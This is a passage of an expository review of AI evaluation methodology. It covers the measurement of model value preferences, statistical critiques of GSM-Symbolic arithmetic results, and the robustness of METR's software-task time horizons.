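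This shows that the ranking depends on the format, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o has no underlying preference. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked directly, and they saw forced choices as a way to uncover what it denies. An explicit neutral option gives the model an easy way to make the same denial, so both sides could have predicted the result.

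### Neutral answers across 24 models

A wider test suggests that some forced choices contain more information than others. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers in 48.2 to 100 percent of comparisons. "Depends" is a sensible answer to a bare question like "truthfulness or privacy?", so these rates probably overstate how often a model would be neutral about concrete outcomes.

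The team also had the models choose between two actions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas, and ranked the 16 values by which ones the chosen actions served. When the models had to choose in both tests, this ranking often disagreed with the one from the abstract comparisons. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer neutrally in the abstract comparisons and the researchers ranked the values using only its decisive answers. The preferences the model still expressed when it could answer neutrally predicted its choices in the dilemmas much better, so at least those preferences seem to be more than a product of the format.

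When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. This drop is hard to interpret because many models made too few decisive choices for a reliable ranking.

Allowing neutral answers also changed how agreement between the two rankings related to model capability. Among 16 models with scores on a general capability index, more capable models showed slightly less agreement when both tests forced a choice, but the correlation of −0.20 is well within chance. When only the abstract comparisons allowed neutral answers, more capable models showed more agreement, with a correlation of 0.58.

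### Ladders of stronger and weaker statements

If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same alternative. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this principle to test whether preferences extend beyond a fixed list of statements. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. For instance, a ladder might run from a poor generator to an excellent one. People revised some of the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked whether the steps were in a clear order. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed this check.

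The researchers compared every step with the same 30 other statements, asking each question ten times in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven steps of one ladder over one of those statements. A curve passed if it never fell from one step to the next. These two examples show how many times out of 20 the model chose each step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
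|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing curve | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Failing curve | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The curve fails because the model chose step 5 one time fewer than step 4, although step 5 is a better version of the same outcome. The closest curve that never falls has a value of 9.5 at both steps and still explains 99.7 percent of the variance.

On average, 59.5 percent of curves passed across the 16 model configurations. Confusion about the ladders can't explain the failures, because the models chose the higher step about 97 percent of the time when they saw two steps of one ladder side by side. The next table covers the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning (writing out their thinking before answering). It also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

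| Model | Never falls, reasoning off (%) | Never falls, reasoning on (%) | Upward trend, reasoning off (%) | Upward trend, reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

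Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are, and that reasoning usually improves coherence but larger size does not. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with reasoning on and with it off. They caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

The improvement from reasoning is less clear than it looks, because a completely flat curve also passes. A model that never chose any step of a ladder would get a perfect score for it. That score is reasonable if the alternative is better than all seven steps, but a model that ignored the differences between steps would get the same score. Opus 4.6 had the highest share of passing curves, and its average curve was notably flat. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with an upward trend in all six models. Some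 of the added passes may therefore come from curves that became flat rather than better ordered.

Random variation could make the test too strict. If the 20 answers were independent draws, a model whose true probabilities exactly matched the passing curve would pass less than half the time. The researchers reduced this problem by setting the models to give their most probable answer, and report that most results were close to 0 or 20.

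The ladder results also conflict less with the original study than their headline figures suggest. *Utility Engineering* scored one pair at a time, whereas a curve combines seven pairs. If predictions are right for 92 percent of pairs and the errors are independent, all seven will be right for 56 percent of curves. Ajayi and colleagues found that a step's position on the ladder helped predict choices they had held back, so the models clearly respond to the steps. But the models don't order the steps precisely when comparing them with something else.

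The test's results also depend on which outcomes it includes. Scores were lowest on religion and personal freedom, and the researchers link this to real moral disagreement in the training data. But only one of the 100 ladders is about religion and three are about personal freedom, compared with 29 about US politics.

### Preferences as incentives

A replication with newer models provides the strongest support for the original measurements. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals, and adopting political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4 percent and a minimum of 88.9 percent. The choices also passed the researchers' checks for cycles. For any one religion, species or country,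 utility rose almost perfectly with the number saved.

Part of this accuracy may come from easy pairs. For every model, the three highest-ranked country outcomes each saved 60 people, and the three lowest each saved one. A chooser that looked only at the number of people saved would get many comparisons right without ranking countries. These numbers can't explain all of the accuracy, because the policies had no such numbers and accuracy on them was still 92.1 percent.

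Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the preferred outcomes work as incentives. They asked the models to enter a competition with essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The promised outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome.

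Entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 percent of the decided comparisons, with a 95 percent interval from 48.7 to 53.6 percent. The test could detect differences in effort, because entries written under a prompt urging the model to do its best won 76.8 percent of the time. Promised outcomes could also have an effect, since entries written for a harmful cause won 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no promised outcome.

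Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motives that affect behavior elsewhere. Their conclusion is convincing for the quality of written work, but a model might do equally good work for every client and still favor some outcomes when choosing between outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models also named their highest-utility option in more than 60 percent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

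### Invented or weak?

In Zhou and Ackerman's forced choices between countries, all seven models gave their highest rankings to outcomes involving poorer countries, such as Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Yemen. Five of the models ranked Saudi Arabia among the lowest three. Something systematic in the models produces this pattern, but it could be a judgment about where help is most needed rather than about whose lives are worth more.

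It is unclear whether the pattern affects the model's answers when it can decline to choose. Varying the number of lives while keeping the neutral option would help to answer this. Suppose a model compares one Japanese life with N American lives. It chooses the Japanese life when N is below 2, has no preference from 2 to 50, and chooses the American lives above 50. The midpoint of the neutral range, calculated as a geometric mean, is √(2 × 50) = 10, which matches the tenfold exchange rate from forced choices. The forced ranking would then have revealed a real but weak preference. If the neutral range instead ran from five Japanese lives against one American life to one Japanese life against five American lives, its midpoint would be 1, and the forced format would have created the tenfold exchange rate.

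Khan and colleagues' data can't locate the middle of this range, because all of GPT-4o's answers fell within it. A model that has learned to call all lives equal might answer "no preference" at any ratio. In that case, researchers could force the model to choose in the pairs on which it is neutral, then check whether those choices predict its decisions about the same pairs in realistic tasks, such as dividing a relief budget. If the predictions were no better than chance, that would suggest that the forced-choice format had created the preference. Mahajan and colleagues ran a similar test, but they dropped the neutral comparisons from their rankings, so their improved correlations apply only to preferences that models expressed without being forced.

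## Reworded arithmetic problems and the claim that models cannot reason

School arithmetic problems have right answers, but a model's score still depends on which problems and numbers researchers choose. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the names and numbers in 100 well-known problems, and most of the 25 language models they tested scored lower on the new versions. They took this as a sign that the models don't genuinely reason. Later analyses found that chance and the larger numbers in the new versions could explain much of the drop.

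### A template and its fillings

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school math problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The problems are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of the test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new sets of 100 problems.

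In one template, someone gets out building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings for a nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls. The solver is given the new total number of toys and has to find how many balls were in the tube. The first filling below, about someone called Valeria, comes from the released data, and the second is an example of what the template allows.

| Blank | Original problem | Range in template | First filling | Second filling |
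|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 71 | 12 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 47 | 25 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 | 238 | 177 |
| Bouncy balls (answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 90 | 100 |

The steps are the same each time: add the first three numbers and subtract the sum from the total.

### The drop in scores

Of the 25 models, 22 had a lower average score on the new problems than on the originals. Scores also varied among the 50 new sets, by about 15 percentage points for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Adding clauses that required further calculation lowered most models' scores sharply. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 82.1 percent to 64.8 percent with one extra clause and 44.8 percent with two. OpenAI's o1-preview was an exception, and its score stayed above 92 percent.

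Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, which excludes repeating steps seen before. They hypothesized that the models were imitating solutions from their training data, and that this was why the scores changed when only the details of a problem changed.

### How much a score varies by chance

A score on 100 problems is a rough estimate. If a model solves 80 percent of such problems in the long run, the usual 95 percent margin is

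1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.078

or about 8 points either way. Mathstral-7b, a model specialized in mathematics, scored exactly 80 percent on the originals. Its average of 74.0 percent on the new problems is therefore within the range that chance allows.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) applied this reasoning to all the models. The table shows six of them, with the critics' Wilson intervals, which are slightly asymmetric.

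| Model | Originals (%) | 95% interval | New problems (%) | Inside interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 89 to 98 | 94.9 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 80 to 93 | 82.1 | Yes |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79 to 92 | 79.1 | Barely |
| Mathstral-7b | 80 | 71 to 87 | 74.0 | Yes |
| Phi-2 | 53 | 43 to 62 | 41.4 | No |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42 | 33 to 52 | 30.5 | No |

When the critics tested each model separately, 21 of the 25 showed no significant difference. Three did worse on the new problems (Phi-2, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Gemma-7b), and Llama3-8b did better. The critics also tested seven models together, chosen from different families or generations because related models tend to make similar mistakes. This gave weak evidence of a general decline, with a p-value of 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest.

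Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops for most models using a different test, which compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were exact. For Mathstral, the 50 scores had a standard deviation of 3.49 points, so the standard error of their average was 3.49/√50, or 0.49 points. By this test, the 6-point drop appears to be about 12 standard errors. But the original score also comes from only 100 problems, each with a single set of numbers, and testing more new sets of numbers can't make that score more precise.

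The variation among the new sets is not surprising either. If Mathstral had a 74 percent chance of solving each problem, scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which is more than the observed 3.49.

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. Their example is a pupil who always solves primary-school problems and never solves high-school ones. On a test with ten of each, the pupil always scores 50 percent, whereas the score would vary if each answer were a coin toss. In their view, someone who truly understands a problem should solve every version that differs only in its names, and Gemma2-9b does not. This is good evidence that the model is inconsistent, but an inconsistent model can still have the same average score on old and new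 problems.

### A random effect for each question

The original and new problems come from the same 100 templates, some of which are much harder than others. The critics didn't have the models' answers to individual questions, so they had to treat the two sets as unrelated. A test that doesn't account for the shared templates can miss a real difference.

In May 2026, other researchers addressed this by running 20 open-weight models again, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and fitting a mixed model to the individual answers. A mixed model combines fixed effects, such as the effect of changing the problems, with random effects, in this case one for each question. In simplified notation, it is

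log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁ · new + u_q

where p is the probability of a correct answer and "new" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version. The term u_q is the random effect of question q. It is positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones, and the researchers assume that it follows a bell curve across questions. This treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, as Clark wanted psychologists to do with words.

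The key number is β₁, because e^β₁ is an odds ratio that is below 1 if the new versions are harder. Mathstral's odds ratio was 0.47. If Mathstral has a 90 percent chance of solving a question in its original form, its odds fall from 9 to about 4.2 on the new version, so its chance falls to 81 percent. On a question one standard deviation easier, its chance falls only from 99.1 to 98.2 percent.

The drop was significant for 8 of the 20 models, but only for Phi-2 after correcting for the number of models tested. The other models may still have been affected, since 19 of the 20 scored lower on the new problems and scores fell by an average of 5.3 points. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to contain easy numbers, every model would have scored higher on them.

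The new results also cast doubt on two of the four significant differences that the critics had found. The table published by Mirzadeh and colleagues gives the same average, 25.6 percent, for Gemma-7b and for the version trained to follow instructions, and 74.6 percent for both versions of Llama3-8b. In the re-evaluation, the instruction-trained versions scored 22.8 and 69.9 percent, fairly close to the published figures, but the base versions scored 47.7 and 47.4 percent. The published table probably repeats the instruction-trained models' scores in the rows for the base models. If so, clerical errors produced both the apparent drop in Gemma-7b's score and the apparent improvement in Llama3-8b's.

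### Larger numbers

The template about toys can't produce the original problem, because its smallest total is 100 and the original total is 62. The critics noticed this in 2025 and measured how often two models made mistakes in simple additions. From this they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in the toy problem right 82.1 percent of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6 percent of the time with smaller ranges that include the original values. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was less than one percentage point.

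Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the numbers had not grown much overall and that modern models handle them well. They checked the equations Gemma2-9b-it wrote and found that 98.9 percent were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the new problems. With three calculations per problem, that 0.6-point difference would lower the model's score by less than 2 points, but its reported drop was 7.9 points.

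The 2026 re-evaluation compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of problems and found a clear shift toward larger values in the new set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.12, which means that at the cutoff where the two sets differed most, the share of numbers below the cutoff was 12 percentage points smaller in the new problems.

The researchers then added the size of each problem's numbers to the mixed model. The table shows the eight AI models whose drops were significant before the correction for multiple tests.

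| Model | Originals (%) | New problems (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
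| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |

Four of the eight drops were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for number size, but the estimated effect (the logarithm of the odds ratio) for those four models shrank by only about a fifth to a half. The rest could be chance, or a real effect too small to detect with 100 questions.

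### The failures that remained

To find out what caused the drops, the researchers repeated the test on these eight models with four other prompt formats. Two used ordinary language, and one of these had the model list the known quantities before solving the problem. The other two asked for a short Python program to do the arithmetic.

Phi-2 still did worse on the new problems in both ordinary-language formats, but not when it wrote programs, which suggests that it had trouble with the calculations. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the prompt had it list the quantities, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to which object. Llama-3-8B did poorly in the new formats even on the original problems, where its score fell from 55 percent to 21 and 16 percent in the two ordinary-language formats, and it often gave no answer. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral were the only models for which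 the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data.

The researchers acknowledge that these diagnoses are tentative. They come from many separate tests on the same 100 questions, and individual answers don't always fit them. For instance, one problem asks about the price of hiring a car from 3 PM to 9 PM when the price doubles after the first paid hour. Phi-2 kept doubling the price past the forty-fifth hour, which is not a calculation error. On the problem about Valeria's toys, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 made both an arithmetic mistake and a reasoning mistake. It added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148, then subtracted the total from this sum instead of the other way round, and concluded that the problem contained an error.

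### Searching for difficult fillings

A template can have far more fillings than researchers test. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a GSM-Symbolic template about peeling and cooking food. That template's ranges and conditions allow 2,096 combinations of numbers, even without changing the names and foods. Fifty random fillings may include few of the hardest ones for a model.

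Mondorf and colleagues therefore searched for hard fillings. They measured the distance between a model's activations while answering a problem and its activations on correctly solved versions of that problem, then changed one blank at a time to increase this distance. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM-Symbolic problems, a version the model got wrong had a larger distance than one it got right about 80 percent of the time. The search produced accuracy drops up to five times larger than random fillings did. In the examples they examined, medium distances mostly went with small arithmetic errors, and large distances often with solutions that made little sense.

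The search shows that a good average can hide serious failures. But because it looks for fillings that the model gets wrong, the size of the drop does not indicate how well the model does on typical problems.

### Memory, arithmetic or reasoning

A model could do worse on the new problems because it had memorized the originals, because the new arithmetic is harder, or because it reasons poorly. If the old and new problems are equally hard, poor reasoning would lower both scores, so it can explain the drop only if something else helped the model with the originals, such as having seen their solutions.

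Changing only the names is a weak test for memorization because the answer stays the same. A model that had memorized 14 as the answer to the toy problem would still be right if the aunt had another name. Changing the numbers makes the memorized answer useless, but it often makes the arithmetic harder too. Memorization and harder arithmetic could therefore each explain why changing the names has a small effect and changing the numbers has a larger one.

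A better test would use new numbers that are the same size as the originals and require about as many carries. If the scores still fell, memorization would be the likely cause. Having the model write a program separates arithmetic from the rest of the problem. In the 2026 re-evaluation, only one of the eight models had a significant drop with the simpler program format, and none did with the more structured one. This suggests that arithmetic caused much of these models' difficulty, although the program format also changes how the solutions look and could disrupt memorized patterns.

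### Irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues had stronger evidence from another experiment, in which they added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Such clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9 to 63.1 percent and o1-preview's from 92.7 to 77.4 percent. The critics confirmed that the drop was significant for all 25 models.

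Some models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, or eight other problems with irrelevant clauses. A post in ICLR Blogposts pointed out that this fits poorly with the original explanation, because a model that relies on matching patterns should have been able to use the patterns in these examples.

An added clause might make a problem harder just by making it longer and adding numbers. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, checked this by adding neutral clauses with the same length and the same numbers. The distracting clauses still hurt Llama-3.3-70B's performance more. They traced the failures to the layers where the model selects which operations to perform, before it fills in the numbers. Strengthening components that oppose the wrong plan corrected about half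 of the failures. So the model was treating the clause as an instruction to calculate something, but this could be a reasonable reading of an ambiguous problem.

Some of the original clauses are ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Mirzadeh and colleagues counted leaving out the donated items as an error, but a reader could fairly wonder why the problem mentions them.

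A 2026 replication tested how much this matters for newer models. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones, which gave 945 usable problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and accepted only 117. For example, it accepted a bulk discount that didn't apply to the quantity in the problem, but rejected a remark that three of a player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three.

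The replication found nearly the same drop as the original study when it used all 945 problems. On the 117 accepted problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so progress since 2024 can't explain its smaller drop.

The filter may have made the test too easy, because a clause that confuses GPT-5.5 could also confuse other models. As the judge, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about 36 percent of the problems and GPT-5.5 only 12 percent, but the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either judge. A sample of 117 problems could miss a drop of a few points, but not a drop of 30 points.

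## Task length as a measure of AI progress

A percentage score on a test is hard to relate to the work people do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore expresses performance on software tasks as an amount of human time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes in about half of its attempts. METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, and the horizons have risen roughly exponentially since 2019.

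Forecasters rely heavily on this trend. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) used a horizon that doubles every four to seven months to estimate whether AI research could keep accelerating itself without more computing power or researchers. The acceleration continued in 49 percent of the simulations. But the horizon depends on which tasks METR gives the models, so the trend could depend on them too.

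### From successes and failures to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, which is a model connected to tools that let it work in many steps, then makes six attempts at the same task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

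Here t is the human time, h is the 50 percent horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. For an agent with h = 64 minutes and β = 1, each fourfold increase in task length divides the odds of success by four.

| Human time | 4 min | 16 min | 64 min | 256 min | 1,024 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 16 |
| Success rate | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

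In practice, METR finds the h and β that best fit the agent's observed successes and failures. The agent succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), as METR (2026) explains in a note on its modeling assumptions. In the example, the 80 percent horizon is 16 minutes. If β were 0.5, it would be 4 minutes, with the same 50 percent horizon.

METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations that the horizon is the amount of human labor an AI can replace. Many readers mistake it for the time an AI can work on its own, but the AI usually works much faster than people do. The chance of success also varies among tasks at the horizon, rather than being 50% for each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on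 the rest.

### How the choice of tasks could shape the trend

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources, and the version METR introduced in 2026 has 228. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes RE-Bench as research engineering tasks in machine learning, HCAST as a more general set of challenging software tasks, and SWAA as smaller tasks that involve operating computer software.

Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that the human times for the long ones are more often guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or 15 to 25 months of progress at the rates Tadepalli cites. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable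 with this suite.

METR's intervals account for chance in which tasks were selected. To calculate them, METR repeatedly resamples the groups of related tasks, then the tasks within each group, then the attempts. But resampling can only reuse tasks already in the suite, so it can't show how the results would change if METR had included other kinds of long task.

The kind of task also changes with length, because the shortest tasks come mostly from SWAA. An agent that is good at operating software but poor at research would succeed often on short tasks and rarely on long ones, even if length itself made no difference. Because length and content vary together, this design has the same weakness as training the test-detecting probes on only two of four cells.

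Finally, the logistic curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Suppose each doubling normally adds one unit of difficulty, but the four doublings from 2 to 32 minutes add only 0.2 units each. If models improve by one unit every six months, the horizon takes six months to go from 1 to 2 minutes, then less than five months to go from 2 to 32, then six months again to reach 64. A plot of these horizons would show a sudden leap even though the models had improved steadily. With different tasks in the middle range, the leap might disappear.

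### A curve that can bend

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked for such uneven steps in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. In their simpler model,

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

where α is the AI's ability and f is the spline. The curve can only stay level or rise as tasks get longer, and it is the same for all 26 AIs. METR had tried splines before without improving its predictions, but it had fitted a separate one to each AI, which left much less data for each curve.

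The second model also gives every task its own difficulty, which can be higher or lower than the task's length suggests. It allows for similarities between related tasks and between repeated attempts at the same task.

The fitted curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two steps look the same on METR's plot because each is a tenfold increase.

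To check that the bend wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 groups of related tasks into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. Both of their models beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of prediction quality. Most of the improvement came from AIs whose time horizons METR had estimated at between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual AIs, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling them.

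The revised horizons differ most for six AIs in that 2-to-15-minute range, and some fall outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. GPT-4, at about 4 minutes on the straight-line fit, is from this generation. For the strongest AIs, the straight line and the two new models give nearly the same success curves, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than the current figures.

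It is less clear why the curve is flat. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes may be about equally hard for AIs, or METR may have happened to choose harder tasks at the short end and easier ones at the long end. Errors in the human times could also flatten the curve. Nguyen and Fithian take those times as given, but 29 percent of them are expert judgments rather than measurements from people's attempts. Their test on held-out groups makes it unlikely that a few groups produced the bend, but all the groups come from the same suite. New tasks in this range would provide a better test.

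### What becomes of the overall trend

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also plotted the AIs' abilities, the α values from their second model, without converting them to minutes. Unexpectedly, the rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. They were visibly closer to METR's plot than the second model's own horizons were.

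Each ability estimate draws on an AI's results on every task, so a flat stretch in the middle has little effect on it. METR's straight-line fit seems to measure much the same thing as these estimates. The steady rise on the plot can therefore be real even if the labels on the vertical axis are wrong in places. Readers can still use the plot to judge whether models are improving at a steady rate, but they need the corrected curve to tell when models began to handle half-hour tasks.

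The human completion times are another possible weakness. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the time horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

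An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the slope and the doubling time don't change. The slope was also unchanged when the scaling-law grids were off center by a constant amount.

An error in measured task length that grows with the length of the task would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are. The measured increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is about 7.5 doublings. If the professionals on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those on the shortest, the true increase would be about 8.5 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 12 percent shorter than METR's estimate.

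### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

Researchers can also check a trend by recalculating it with each benchmark removed in turn. A June 2026 study of answers that models give without written reasoning did this. The doubling time it estimated stayed within its error bars whichever benchmark was removed, so no single benchmark was responsible for the trend.

The result doesn't carry over directly to METR's suite. Answering a question without written reasoning is very different from working through a software project with tools, so the two studies could have different weaknesses. METR's suite also has only three sources, which cover tasks of different lengths. Removing SWAA would remove most of the shortest tasks and much of the evidence about early models. If the trend then changed, we couldn't tell whether the cause was the kind of task removed or the missing lengths.

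The check also cannot detect a fault that all the benchmarks share. If every benchmark consists of self-contained problems with answers that a computer can score, the trend could remain after every removal and still not apply to other work.

### What the public data can identify

AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks. One possible explanation is that an agent runs some risk of a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work. In 2025, Toby Ord found that a constant risk per human minute explained METR's data well. In 2026, after later analyses fitted more flexible curves, he concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success rate against task length can't support that conclusion, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks.

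An example with two kinds of task shows why. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy, and an agent's chance of still being on track halves every 10 minutes on hard tasks and every 1,000 minutes on easy ones. The success rate is 75 percent on 10-minute tasks, 46.7 percent on 100-minute tasks and 46.4 percent on 110-minute tasks. The first 10 minutes therefore seem to eliminate a quarter of the attempts, while the 10 minutes after minute 100 seem to eliminate fewer than one in a hundred. The risk of failure per minute is constant within every task, and it only appears to decline because almost all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones. METR's logistic curve could have come from risks that fall, stay constant or rise within a task whenever the 80 percent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon.

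METR's public data include repeated attempts at each task, which help distinguish these explanations. In 83 percent of cases, an AI's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that this would happen in only about 60 percent of cases if success depended on length alone and the attempts were independent. Tasks of the same length therefore vary greatly in difficulty for a given AI.

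But even with repeated attempts, researchers can infer how the risk of failure changes within a task only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Each METR task has a single length, and the data record only whether the agent finished it. Zhao shows that researchers usually can't detect from such data that this assumption is false, whatever statistical method they use.

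Zhao therefore tested the assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where the first 24 steps of a 48-step chain were identical to a separate 24-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short chain, but only 573 of 800 at the long one. With chains of 48 and 96 steps, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a gap of 31.5 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt rather than from producing more steps. The results show that the same work can become harder when it is part of something longer, but these are small models on an artificial task, so the size of the effect may not apply to METR's agents.

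### Longer and less tidy tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did less well where the work required judgment. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

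Companies' own data also suggest that the length of the horizon depends strongly on the tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real internal research work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

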